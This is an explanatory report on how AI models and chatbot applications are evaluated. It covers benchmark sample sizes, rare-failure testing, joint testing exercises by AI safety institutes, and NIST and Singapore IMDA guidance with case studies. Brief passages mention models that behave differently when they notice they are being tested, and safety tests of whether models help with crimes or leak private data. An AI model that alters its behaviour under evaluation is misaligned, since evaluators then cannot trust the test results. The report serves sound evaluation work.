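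Many benchmarks are too small for the comparisons people make with them. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. If two models average 90% on it with one run each, a statistical test that ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions can reliably detect only a gap of about 8 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) cites a 2026 study by The Machine Learning Society that found many published gaps between models are within the margin of error. It also cites Card and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that common experiments in language processing were too small to detect the effects researchers claimed.

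The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends power analysis where possible, along with several runs of each question to measure random variation. It also recommends that evaluators who improve their prompts by trial and error do so on separate questions. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside 70% to 80% of a benchmark for this, or a smaller share if the benchmark is very large. A 200-question test would then have only 40 to 60 questions left for the final score. With 50 questions and five runs, the shop's generalized interval would grow from ±3.8 to about ±7.5 points.

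Another approach is to keep testing until the result is precise enough. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method that adds answers until the interval narrows to a width set in advance. On mathematics benchmarks, the method gave more stable rankings from fewer answers than Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. But if the extra answers are to the same problems, the interval for generalized accuracy can't shrink below the limit set by the number of problems.

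### Rare failures

A test that measures average accuracy well can still miss a rare but serious failure. If 0.01% of a chatbot's replies are dangerously wrong and it answers 1,000 customers a day, it gives one such reply every ten days on average. A footnote in IMDA's Starter Kit says that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk.

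Testing 10,000 prompts is not enough to reliably find a failure that occurs on average once in 10,000 prompts. If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of causing a failure, the chance that n prompts cause none is 0.9999 to the power n. For 10,000 prompts this is 37%, so a tester would see at least one failure only 63% of the time.

| Chance of seeing at least one failure | Prompts needed |
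|---|---|
| 63% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 46,000 |
| 99.99% | 92,100 |

The footnote cites AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which describes tests that specialist firms ran on 17 organizations' AI applications. The figure appears there in a guest column by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI. He wrote that "catching" a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts, but gave no calculation. The figure is not a result of the pilot, in which most testers used a few hundred cases. He may have chosen 10,000 because that many prompts produce one failure on average at that rate. Both documents use the figure to argue that brute-force testing is impractical. The correct number is about nine times as large, which makes that argument stronger.

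A small test with no failures is weak evidence of safety. After n prompts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and more edge cases where the risk is higher. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% after 50 prompts, or about 1.5% after 200.

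The calculation also requires each answer to come from a different prompt. Suppose the chatbot always fails on one customer question in 10,000 and never on the others. A tester who runs 100 questions 100 times each collects 10,000 answers but has only a 1% chance of including a question that causes the failure.

An imperfect grader adds to the work. If an LLM judge passes 20% of wrong answers, the tester needs about 115,000 prompts instead of 92,100. If the judge also fails 5% of correct answers, even 92,100 prompts would produce about 4,600 false alarms for people to check.

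Testers can reduce these numbers by guessing where failures are likely. Suppose 1% of customers ask about returning gifts without a receipt, the chatbot gives a dangerously wrong reply to 1% of those questions, and these replies account for the whole 0.01% failure rate. A test of gift questions alone needs only about 920 prompts for 99.99% confidence. But the tester has to know how often customers ask gift questions to convert the 1% failure rate into an overall rate, and the test doesn't measure failures on other questions.

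## Several institutes testing the same model

A confidence interval accounts for the randomness in the model's choice of words and for the questions that the tester happened to use. It doesn't account for the tester's other decisions, such as how to word the prompt, how long an answer may be, and which part of the answer the scoring program reads. Rerunning the test can't reveal the effect of these decisions, because every run repeats them.

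Other sciences have a standard remedy. Suppose a laboratory measures the lead in a water sample ten times and gets ten nearly identical results. If its instrument reads 5% too high, all ten are wrong by the same proportion, and their close agreement is misleading. An organizer therefore sends portions of the same sample to several laboratories and compares the results. Measurement scientists use "repeatability" for the agreement among one laboratory's own results and "reproducibility" for the agreement between laboratories. The two kinds of variation add up:

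variance of a result from any laboratory = variance within a laboratory + variance between laboratories

A laboratory working alone can estimate only the first term. The Network has run three exercises that provide evidence about the second, one in autumn 2024 and two in 2025. They mostly used open models, which suit such comparisons because every institute can download the same file.

### The pilot

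In October and November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and their technical staff met every week. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results. All three used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, the reading test that includes unanswerable questions, which they chose to measure hallucination. The network's members knew that both benchmarks were probably saturated, but accepted this because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

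| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD 2.0 F1 (%) | Prompt used on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, no examples, reasoning written out |

On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before the answer. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet the first results differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two settings. One was the token limit, because if it is too low, the model stops in the middle of a calculation and the program finds no final answer. The other was parsing, or how the program picks the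 answer out of the text.

After debugging, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so about 83 more answers from the same model counted as correct. The ± figures match the standard error of a single run on that many questions, about half a point, and the correction was more than ten times as large. If Singapore had worked alone and published 89.9%, readers could not have known that the figure was too low.

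The institutes' final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they reached it after seeing each other's results. A team that knows the others got about 96% has good reason to look for faults that lowered its own score, but much less reason to look for faults that raised it. The first, uncorrected results are a better guide to how much competent teams differ when they work independently.

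The SQuAD 2.0 results differed for another reason. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much this mattered, and the US team spent extra time optimizing its own. The highest and lowest scores were 9.4 points apart, even though there was no error to correct. The variance between the institutes' scores was about 22, compared with at most 0.16 within each institute, so more than 99% of the variation came from the choice of method. Because the three institutes chose their methods on purpose, their results can't show how much laboratories typically differ, but they do show how widely scores can vary among reasonable methods.

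The American score isn't necessarily the right one, because the UK's prompt was closer to a plain request, while the American prompt was closer to a test of what the model can do. The extra points also may not reflect more accurate answers. F1 counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, so detailed instructions could raise it just by getting the model to reply with a bare phrase instead of a sentence. The institutes chose the benchmark to measure hallucination, but Singapore AISI published only one F1 score per institute, with no separate figure for the unanswerable questions, so the results don't show how often Llama made up an answer.

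If a developer publishes a score of 82.7% ± 0.3 on a reading test, another competent laboratory could still get 73%, far outside the stated margin. If a rival's model then scores 78% in somebody else's test, the reader can't tell which model is better. The comparison would be sound if different methods shifted every model's score by the same amount, but the pilot tested only one model, so it gave no evidence on that.

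The US institute also ran MMMLU, a general-knowledge test, in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples in the prompt were always in English, which may explain part of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help prepare such tests.

### Grading in ten languages

The second exercise, in early 2025, applied that conclusion. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part of the exercise. The prompts tested safeguards, such as whether a model would help with a crime or reveal private information. The results provide little evidence about factual accuracy, but people checked an LLM judge's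 verdicts in every language, which is useful evidence about measurement.

The design also differed from the pilot's. Singapore ran the models and the judge in all ten languages, and each institute then graded the answers in languages its staff knew. This made good use of the members' skills, but in most of the exercise the institutes were no longer measuring the same thing. Because each language had its own human graders, a difference between two languages could come from the model, the judge or the strictness of the graders.

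The judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the rate was 5% or less. Telugu and Farsi have relatively little training data, so their high rates are unsurprising. Japanese has more, and stricter graders may partly explain why its rate was the highest. Most languages had few graders and little cross-checking, and some graders changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again.

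A disagreement rate also depends on the question the graders answered. The French institute found that the judge and the human graders disagreed 3% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. On two of the three datasets, they disagreed 8% of the time on whether it was a refusal. Readers can't tell from the headline figure of 8.3% for French which question it describes.

The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. A judge with the same weakness could pass a medical answer that opens with sound advice and ends with a wrong dose. In Farsi, the judge recognized a refusal only if it came at the start of the answer. The judge also gave different grades to the English and Farsi versions of a story about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The hero had a Western name in the English version and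 an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

Some of the problems were in the test itself, and these apply equally to tests of accuracy:

- **Answers that depend on the place.** One prompt assumed that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was under copyright. The Canadian grader, who judged the Cantonese answers by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that its copyright there expired in 2016.
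- **Passes by mistake.** A prompt in French told a model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first Moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world. It passed because it had not discussed space, although its answer was wrong.
- **Replies in the wrong language.** Asked in Cantonese, one of the models answered entirely in English half of the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Its "Cantonese" score mostly describes its behaviour in two other languages.

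A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity tasks, for which the members agreed on all the prompts beforehand. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this shortened the review and avoided much of the work that had been needed to reconcile results after the pilot.

### Agents and changes of setting

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report both parts in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

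In Singapore's part, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Two LLM judges and human graders assessed the full record of each attempt. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of attempts, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the report, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

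These rates are much higher than in the second exercise, probably because the record of an agent's work is harder to grade than a single reply. A change in procedure may also have contributed. After feedback from the second exercise, the organizers kept the judges' verdicts off the graders' main sheet to avoid influencing the graders. If graders in the second exercise could easily see the verdicts, some probably leaned towards agreeing with them, which would make the earlier disagreement rates too low.

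The human graders also checked each record for hallucinated content, such as invented tool names or task details, and found none in at least 89% of the records for every combination of agent and language. But the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, so records without hallucinations often came from failed tasks. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about ±8 points, too wide to rank languages that differ by only a few points. Seah and colleagues point out that two percentage points amount to about three tasks, and they give more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

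In the cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran two open models, called Model E and Model F, with identical settings to check that their systems matched. They used two sets of problems, Cybench (40 difficult tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text in a computer system. Each institute then changed individual settings while keeping the others constant.

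| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Lower success rate for one model, little effect on the other |
| Token limit doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| Different instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| One tool removed | No significant effect |

Changing the wording of the prompt moved the SQuAD 2.0 score by more than nine points but made no clear difference in the agent tests. The scoring may explain this, because an agent either finds the hidden string or doesn't, whereas an F1 score on a reading test depends on how the model phrases its answer. The institutes also tried only a few variations on a small number of tasks, so they could have missed moderate effects.

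The temperature result bears on the question the pilot left open, because it shows that a setting can change one model's score but not another's. Two laboratories using different temperatures could therefore disagree about how far apart two models are, or even which is better. Seah and colleagues identify Model E as the model sensitive to temperature in the full report, whereas UK AISI identifies Model F in its summary. The full report is probably right, because it also gives a plausible cause. Model F's software considered only the 64 most likely tokens at each step, which limits the effect of a higher temperature, while Model E's had no such restriction.

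The token limit had distorted the mathematics scores in the pilot, but doubling it on Cybench made almost no difference. Model E used its whole allowance on about 81% of the tasks it failed there, apparently without making progress. UK AISI cautions that more capable models might use extra tokens well, and recommends checking the limit on a comparable model before the main test.

Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. A single attempt would have been weak evidence of whether either model could do a particular task. The agents also ran into problems in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the testers may have been responsible for some of the failures.

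When UK AISI set out the Network's next steps in July 2026, it did not mention a fourth exercise.

### Writing the method down

The first extensive guidance came from the US, where NIST released a draft by CAISI on 30 January 2026, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It is for technical staff who test AI systems at developers, customers or independent evaluators. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI asked commenters which practices were already established and which were only emerging, which suggests that the field is unsettled. NIST appears not to have published a final version.

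*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, builds on this draft and often refers readers to it for detail. The guide is for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks. One such evaluator could be a testing firm hired by the seller of a medical chatbot to find out which of two language models makes fewer mistakes when patients ask about their medicines.

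The firm first writes down why it is testing. Because the seller has to choose a model for everyday use, the firm should measure typical performance instead of the best that either model can do. The firm then defines the measurement construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure. "Correct answers to adults' questions about how to take common medicines, given the official leaflet" is precise enough to test and makes clear that the result will not cover children's doses, whereas "medical knowledge" is too vague. If the ability has several parts, such as finding the right passage and calculating a dose, the firm should measure them separately to see which one fails.

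To choose a benchmark, the firm surveys public ones and records what each claims to measure and how good the evidence for that claim is. Where possible, it reads the questions. It also decides whether each benchmark directly measures what the firm wants to measure, is merely related to it, or predicts a result that matters in practice. Questions from a medical licensing exam, for example, are only related to what patients ask. The firm then checks whether the questions are too easy or too hard to separate the models, whether there are enough of them, and whether the models may have seen them in training. Published scores from other testers help because the firm can check its own set-up against them.

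When comparing models, the Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how the tester grades them. The grading has to be the same for both models, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one may not suit the other. By this standard, the British and American results on SQuAD 2.0 were both legitimate answers to different questions. If the firm spends two days improving the prompt for one model and two hours on the other, though, part of any gap in their scores will reflect the extra work. The guide has no rule requiring equal effort, but under it, evaluators should record every setting they tried and why they kept or dropped it.

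**Separate sets of questions.** According to members, one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation is tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score. This inflates the score in the same way as reporting the best of several noisy results. If the firm tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions and the model's true accuracy is 70% with each, the best prompt will score about 79% on average, provided the errors are independent. On fresh questions, that prompt would score about 70% on average.

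The Network therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into three sets with no questions in common:

| Set | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | Trying things out by hand and seeing how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% | The final score, once all the choices are fixed |

The evaluator shouldn't look at the evaluation set until the end.

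Tuning is legitimate even for a test of everyday performance, provided that the result reflects real use. The seller writes the chatbot's standing instructions, so the firm can reasonably improve those. It shouldn't reword the patients' questions, because patients won't refine their questions when they use the chatbot.

The evaluator records the temperature, the reasoning effort and the company that runs the model. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers process many requests together. Providers may also run the same model differently. Some use quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory and can change its answers. Two laboratories that download the same file or name the same model may therefore be testing slightly different systems.

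The firm first runs a few questions to check that everything works, and only then pays for the full run. It keeps complete logs, records the versions of the model and the test code, and labels each run as debugging, tuning or final. In the pilot, the institutes found the cause of the GSM8K gap by comparing logs and code, which they couldn't have done from the percentages alone.

Faults in a test often don't show in the average score. The model may misread the instructions, decline harmless questions, find the answers online, or behave differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. The provider may also be running it in a degraded form. The Network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the pilot's final agreement. A firm that stops looking for faults when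 its score matches the published one may miss errors that happen to raise the score, and may repeat the developer's errors.

### What the guidance leaves open

The Network deliberately left several subjects out of the guide. The guide doesn't explain how to build a new test, which the medical seller may need to do if no public benchmark covers patients' questions about medicines. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, and the seller needs to know whether a three-point lead is worth paying for. The American draft has a part on analysis and reporting, so the two documents are more useful together. The guide also excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and uplift studies, which NIST's November draft covers.

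The guide also leaves out tests of propensity, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and mainly covers tests of capability. This affects the study of hallucination, because finding an answer in a leaflet is a question of capability, while making one up when the leaflet has none is largely a question of propensity. Evaluators can apply most of the same steps to both, but the advice on getting the best out of a model is poorly suited to testing whether it makes up answers. A prompt that strongly encourages the model to decline will reduce invented answers in the test, and the result will be misleading if the seller's chatbot doesn't use that prompt.

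The members also list questions they haven't settled. They don't know whether a cheaper, smaller version of a test counts as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. There is no robust method for preventing a model from declining harmless test questions. Evaluators also can't yet measure whether a model has noticed that it is being tested unless it writes so in its output.

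After the pilot, the institutes discussed preregistration, which means fixing a test's plan before collecting any results. The guide's glossary describes this as best practice, but none of the guide's steps requires it. The guide also gives no figure for how closely two laboratories' scores should agree, so an evaluator whose score differs from a published one by three points has to decide alone whether the difference indicates an error. The Network could measure how closely laboratories agree by repeating the pilot using the guide. Several institutes would test the same two or three models on a new benchmark, and each would submit its scores before seeing the others'. The spread in scores would show how much of the 9.4-point gap a common method removes.

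## Tests of finished applications

The Network's guide is about testing models with existing benchmarks, so a shop can't rely on it to test its own refund chatbot. IMDA's Starter Kit is the fullest official method for testing a whole application. IMDA collected comments from more than 60 companies on a draft in 2025 and released version 1.0 in January 2026. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, a list of Singapore's official guidance with entries up to May 2026, shows no later version.

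### Choosing the risks and the pass mark

The company first lists the application's uses. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot that summarizes patients' histories and advises staff on how urgently patients need care. For each use, the company considers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts written to override the safeguards. A summary could omit an illness or invent one. The advice on urgency could be wrong or recommend less care for some groups of patients. Leaks matter less here because only staff use the chatbot.

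The company then judges how severe and likely each problem is. Errors are more likely to cause harm if the application acts without a person's approval or writes so much that reviewers can't read it all properly.

Next, the company sets a threshold, the lowest score at which it will release the application. IMDA advises doing this before the test, because a company that has already seen a score of 88% may decide that 85% was good enough. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends a "hard gate" that allows no failures on the test. Otherwise, the company can base the threshold on the performance of the staff who used to do the job, similar products, an earlier version or the underlying model. If none of these is available, IMDA suggests testing the application on a small sample and basing the threshold on the result. This makes setting the threshold in advance less effective, because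 the company will probably choose one that its application already nearly meets.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, provides a testing service for government agencies called Litmus. By default, an application passes if at least 95% of its responses to Litmus's 1,600 prompts are safe, so one that ran all of them could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. IMDA says that even one failure on a high-stakes subject, such as a reply that could mislead citizens, calls for investigation regardless of the score.

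The company may change the threshold after the test if it documents its reasons. It should raise the threshold if the remaining 1% of answers are dangerous, and may lower it if other safeguards will catch the errors. IMDA tells companies not to quietly change thresholds to pass, but outsiders can't check this unless the company published the original threshold.

### Questions inside and outside the domain

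Testers start with output tests. They compare the application's replies to questions in its domain with expected answers, claim by claim if the replies are long. IMDA encourages companies to write their own questions, including common ones and ones where an error would have serious consequences, such as questions about doses.

A chatbot is expected to refuse requests outside its domain. If it always refuses in the same words, a program can check for an exact match. Otherwise, testers use an LLM to judge whether the reply is a refusal. The most useful test requests are close to the domain's boundary. For an application that books flights, IMDA suggests asking it to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket.

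Summaries often have no expected answer, so testers check whether they are grounded in the source document. IMDA describes a way to measure completeness with Ragas, a free testing tool. Ragas picks out key phrases in the source, such as names and places, and writes questions about them. An LLM then tries to answer the questions using only the summary. A summary of a court judgment could name every party and do well on this test, yet leave out why the judge ruled as she did. A summary that copies the source word for word gets full marks for both grounding and completeness, so IMDA also suggests measuring its length.

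Companies can run some of the tests with Moonshot, a free toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023. *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists two tests for hallucination: MMLU, with 17,487 questions, and Facts About Singapore, with 276. Both use multiple-choice or true/false questions about general knowledge. Neither tests grounding, which is whether a chatbot's answers match a source such as a shop's returns page. IMDA refers companies to other software for that. *Starter Kit Cookbooks* also lists a test of short factual answers and a test of summaries as coming soon.

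### Separating retrieval from writing

IMDA compares a RAG application to a student in an open-book exam. The student can fail by opening the wrong chapter, or by opening the right one and then misreading or ignoring it. Three measures separate these faults:

retrieval recall = needed passages retrieved / all needed passages

retrieval precision = needed passages retrieved / all passages retrieved

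grounding = claims that the retrieved passages support / all claims in the reply

Suppose the shop gives customers 30 days to return most products but only 14 days to return headphones, and customers pay the return shipping. A customer asks how long she has to return her headphones and who pays the shipping. To answer, the chatbot needs two passages, the headphone rule and the shipping rule. Its retriever always fetches four passages. The table shows four possible outcomes. In each, the reply correctly says that the customer pays the shipping.

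| What happens | Deadline in the reply | Retrieval recall | Retrieval precision | Grounding | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed passages arrive, and the model follows them | 14 days | 2/2 | 2/4 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| The general 30-day rule arrives instead of the headphone rule | 30 days | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Both needed passages arrive, but the model makes up a deadline | 21 days | 2/2 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
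| No passage about deadlines arrives, and the model guesses correctly | 14 days | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/2 |

A test of the output alone gives the 30-day and 21-day replies the same score, but they need different fixes. The 30-day reply matches what the model received, so the shop has to improve the search. The 21-day reply contradicts a passage the model received, so the shop should change the instructions or the model.

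The chatbot's lucky guess of "14 days" gets full marks on the output test, but the model took the figure from its training data, where 14 days is a common return period. If the shop shortened the headphone deadline to seven days and updated its page, the chatbot would probably still answer 14. IMDA therefore recommends testing the components even when the output looks good.

To calculate recall, the tester needs to know which passages the retriever should have found. If an LLM wrote each test question from a particular passage, the tester can treat that passage as the needed one. But if the shop's FAQ page also states the headphone rule, a retriever that fetches the FAQ page instead gets no credit, even though it found the rule.

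Without a list of the passages needed for an answer, the tester can only ask an LLM judge whether each retrieved passage is relevant. This measures precision but not recall. In the 30-day case, a judge would probably accept the general rule as relevant because it is about return deadlines. Precision would then be 2/4, the same as when everything works, so the tester could not tell from the score that the headphone rule was missing.

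IMDA advises companies to put recall first, since models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages. If recall is high and the answers are still poor, the retriever may be passing on too much irrelevant text.

### Removing the answer on purpose

A tester can also check for guessing by removing the relevant fact and seeing whether the application still answers. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes free software called KnowOrNot that does this. Two of the three researchers work at GovTech and the third at the National University of Singapore.

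An LLM splits a set of documents into single facts and writes a question and answer from each. The software discards questions that are too similar to others, so that ideally only one fact answers each remaining question. For each question, it then removes that fact from the knowledge base and asks the application the question. The right response is always to decline, so nobody has to write an answer key.

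Foo and colleagues tried the method on 331 questions about Singapore's policies on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. The model was a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The basic instruction told it to cite its sources and to indicate when it found no relevant information. A stricter one told it to rely only on the documents supplied and to decline if they did not contain the answer. The researchers also varied how much of the knowledge base the model received. Two people labelled a sample of replies, and the researchers used those labels to choose and refine an LLM judge for the rest. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of replies:

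| Instruction | What the model received | Declined | Fully or partly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No documents | 6 | 78 | 247 |
| Basic | All remaining entries | 88 | 64 | 179 |
| Basic | Five closest entries | 133 | 59 | 139 |
| Strict | All remaining entries | 163 | 42 | 126 |
| Strict | Five closest entries | 201 | 43 | 87 |

The strict instruction helped, but even in the best of these setups the model answered 130 questions it should have declined, and 87 of those answers were mostly wrong. The other 43 were at least partly right, although the model did not have the fact it needed. These lucky guesses would score well on a test of the output alone. The model also declined less often when it received the whole knowledge base than when it received only the five closest entries, perhaps because more related text makes an answer seem better supported.

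These figures apply only when the chatbot's documents lack the needed fact. If 5% of customers ask about something the documents don't cover, and the chatbot gives mostly wrong answers to 26% of those questions, as in the best setup above, it would misinform about 1.3% of all customers in this way. KnowOrNot doesn't measure how often customers ask such questions, so the shop has to estimate that from its customers' real questions.

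Foo and colleagues also tested whether an LLM with web search could catch the wrong answers without seeing the correct ones, as a company might want to do while its chatbot is running. The checker, Google's Gemini, accepted 59% of the mostly wrong answers as factual. When it labeled an answer false, it was right about 99% of the time. A company could reasonably block the answers that such a checker rejects, but shouldn't treat acceptance as evidence that an answer is correct.

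The exact percentages are a poor guide to current models, because GPT-4o is now old. The comparison between subjects is even less reliable. The model declined most often on driving and health insurance, and the researchers suggest that models are least certain about very simple or very specialized questions. But they had only one set of questions for each combination of complexity and specialization, and the health insurance set had 29.

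### What the published cases show

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation launched with IMDA, included FinMate, an application made by the Singapore company Tookitaki. Financial institutions have to investigate alerts about possible money laundering, and FinMate summarizes each case for their investigators. A wrong amount or name could lead an investigator to the wrong decision.

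The testing firm Resaro built realistic alerts from a sample of high-risk cases so that it would know the correct facts. It used 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic errors such as missing values and inconsistent numbers. An LLM extracted the facts from each FinMate summary, and Resaro compared the amounts, dates, names and critical instructions with the correct ones. IMDA describes precision as the measure of hallucination, but a summary that left out the reason for the alert could still have perfect precision. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* also lists recall, grounding and misuse among the tests.

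IMDA's account includes no scores. The samples were large enough to reveal a serious weakness in Mandarin but not a moderate one. If about 90% of the summaries in each language were error-free, the margin of error on the difference between English and Mandarin would be about ±7 percentage points.

If an alert in one of the samples with errors gives two different totals for the same transactions, a summary that repeats one of them is grounded in the alert, but a summary that points out the conflict would be more useful. IMDA does not explain which kind of summary Resaro counted as correct.

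IMDA writes that Tookitaki "engaged" Resaro, which suggests that Tookitaki was the client, though IMDA does not state who paid. Resaro is also a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, one of the pilot's organizers. Resaro therefore had ties to both the company it tested and an organizer of the pilot, though this doesn't mean that the test was biased.

Resaro also tested the search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website, in a separate project with the airline and IMDA. According to Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, the airline and Resaro chose to test for inaccurate and incomplete answers because wrong information about travel requirements could cost money and damage the airline's reputation. An LLM-based system wrote about two-thirds of the 2,800 test questions. The rest were questions from the airline's own tests, altered with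 synonyms or misspellings.

Resaro used LLMs to score the replies claim by claim for precision and recall. It then measured retrieval recall, retrieval precision and grounding to find the source of any errors. It published no scores, and the recall of 0.95 in its article only illustrates what such a figure would mean. The article does not identify who paid for the work.

With 2,800 questions, random error would be only about one percentage point for a 90% accurate assistant. A larger uncertainty is whether the questions resemble those passengers ask. The airline's own questions came from staff in its business units, and an LLM that writes questions from documents may reuse their wording, which makes the right passage easier to find. Resaro ran each question once and gave every claim the same weight, and says both could be improved.

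The third case, GPT-Legal, answers questions about Singapore law and summarizes judgments. The Singapore Academy of Law developed it with IMDA, and it had no outside tester. The developers used ROUGE scores to check legal wording and ran an automated check of whether each sentence in a summary reflected the meaning of the judgment. People then assessed the summaries for factual accuracy and adequacy. IMDA gives no scores and doesn't state how many judgments the developers used.

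Testing changed GPT-Legal. The released version highlights summary paragraphs that have weak support in the judgment, and names that appear in the summary but not in the judgment. It also points readers to the matching text in the judgment. The name check would catch an invented witness but not a summary that swapped the claimant and the defendant, since both names are in the judgment.

These accounts are useful to testers who want to copy the methods, but they don't include scores, so readers can't tell how accurate the applications were or whether a poor result would have delayed a release.

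### Whether the sample is large enough for the pass mark

IMDA concedes that there is no "magic number" behind its minimums of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and it gives no calculation. Suppose the shop sets a threshold of 95% and each prompt is an independent question that the chatbot gets right or wrong. To pass, the chatbot needs 29 correct answers out of 30, 48 out of 50, or 190 out of 200. Its chance of passing depends on its true accuracy:

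| True accuracy | 30 prompts | 50 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 11% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| 97% | 77% | 81% | 96% |

With 50 prompts, a chatbot that gives twice as many wrong answers as the shop allows has about one chance in nine of passing. A chatbot that is 97% accurate, which is comfortably good enough, fails about one time in five. With 200 prompts, both mistakes become rare. A chatbot that is exactly 95% accurate passes a little more than half the time with any of these sample sizes, so a small change in its score can decide the result.

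A stricter shop would release the chatbot only if the test gave 95% confidence that its accuracy was above 95%. That takes at least 59 prompts, even if the chatbot makes no mistakes. IMDA's minimum is therefore enough to find common faults but too small to support a claim of high accuracy.

IMDA also advises companies to break the results down by subtopic. If the shop's 200 prompts cover ten topics equally, each topic has 20, and a single wrong answer moves that topic's score by five percentage points.

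The main argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that errors matter much more in some applications than in others. IMDA also knows less than the company about how people will use the application and what other safeguards it has. But the company profits from releasing the application, while its customers suffer much of the harm from errors. The comparisons IMDA suggests don't remove this conflict of interest. A chatbot can be no worse than its previous version or a competitor's chatbot and still give customers the wrong deadline every day. Publishing the threshold, the number of questions and the score would let customers judge for themselves, and would take little extra work once the test is done.

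Large buyers can also run the tests themselves, though few shops could do so with a chatbot they buy. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, announced a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. CAISI agreed to help the agency choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in agencies' real work.

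### NIST's build-your-own framework

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework gives each organization a method for designing its own assessment, rather than a list of risks to check or scores to calculate. The organization tests the system through a set of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the qualities it wants to measure. For the shop, one quality might be correct refund advice, and an event might be an afternoon in which staff pose as customers.

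Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, describes the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026). The organization sets out its objectives, decides what to measure and how, carries out the measurements, then interprets and questions the results.

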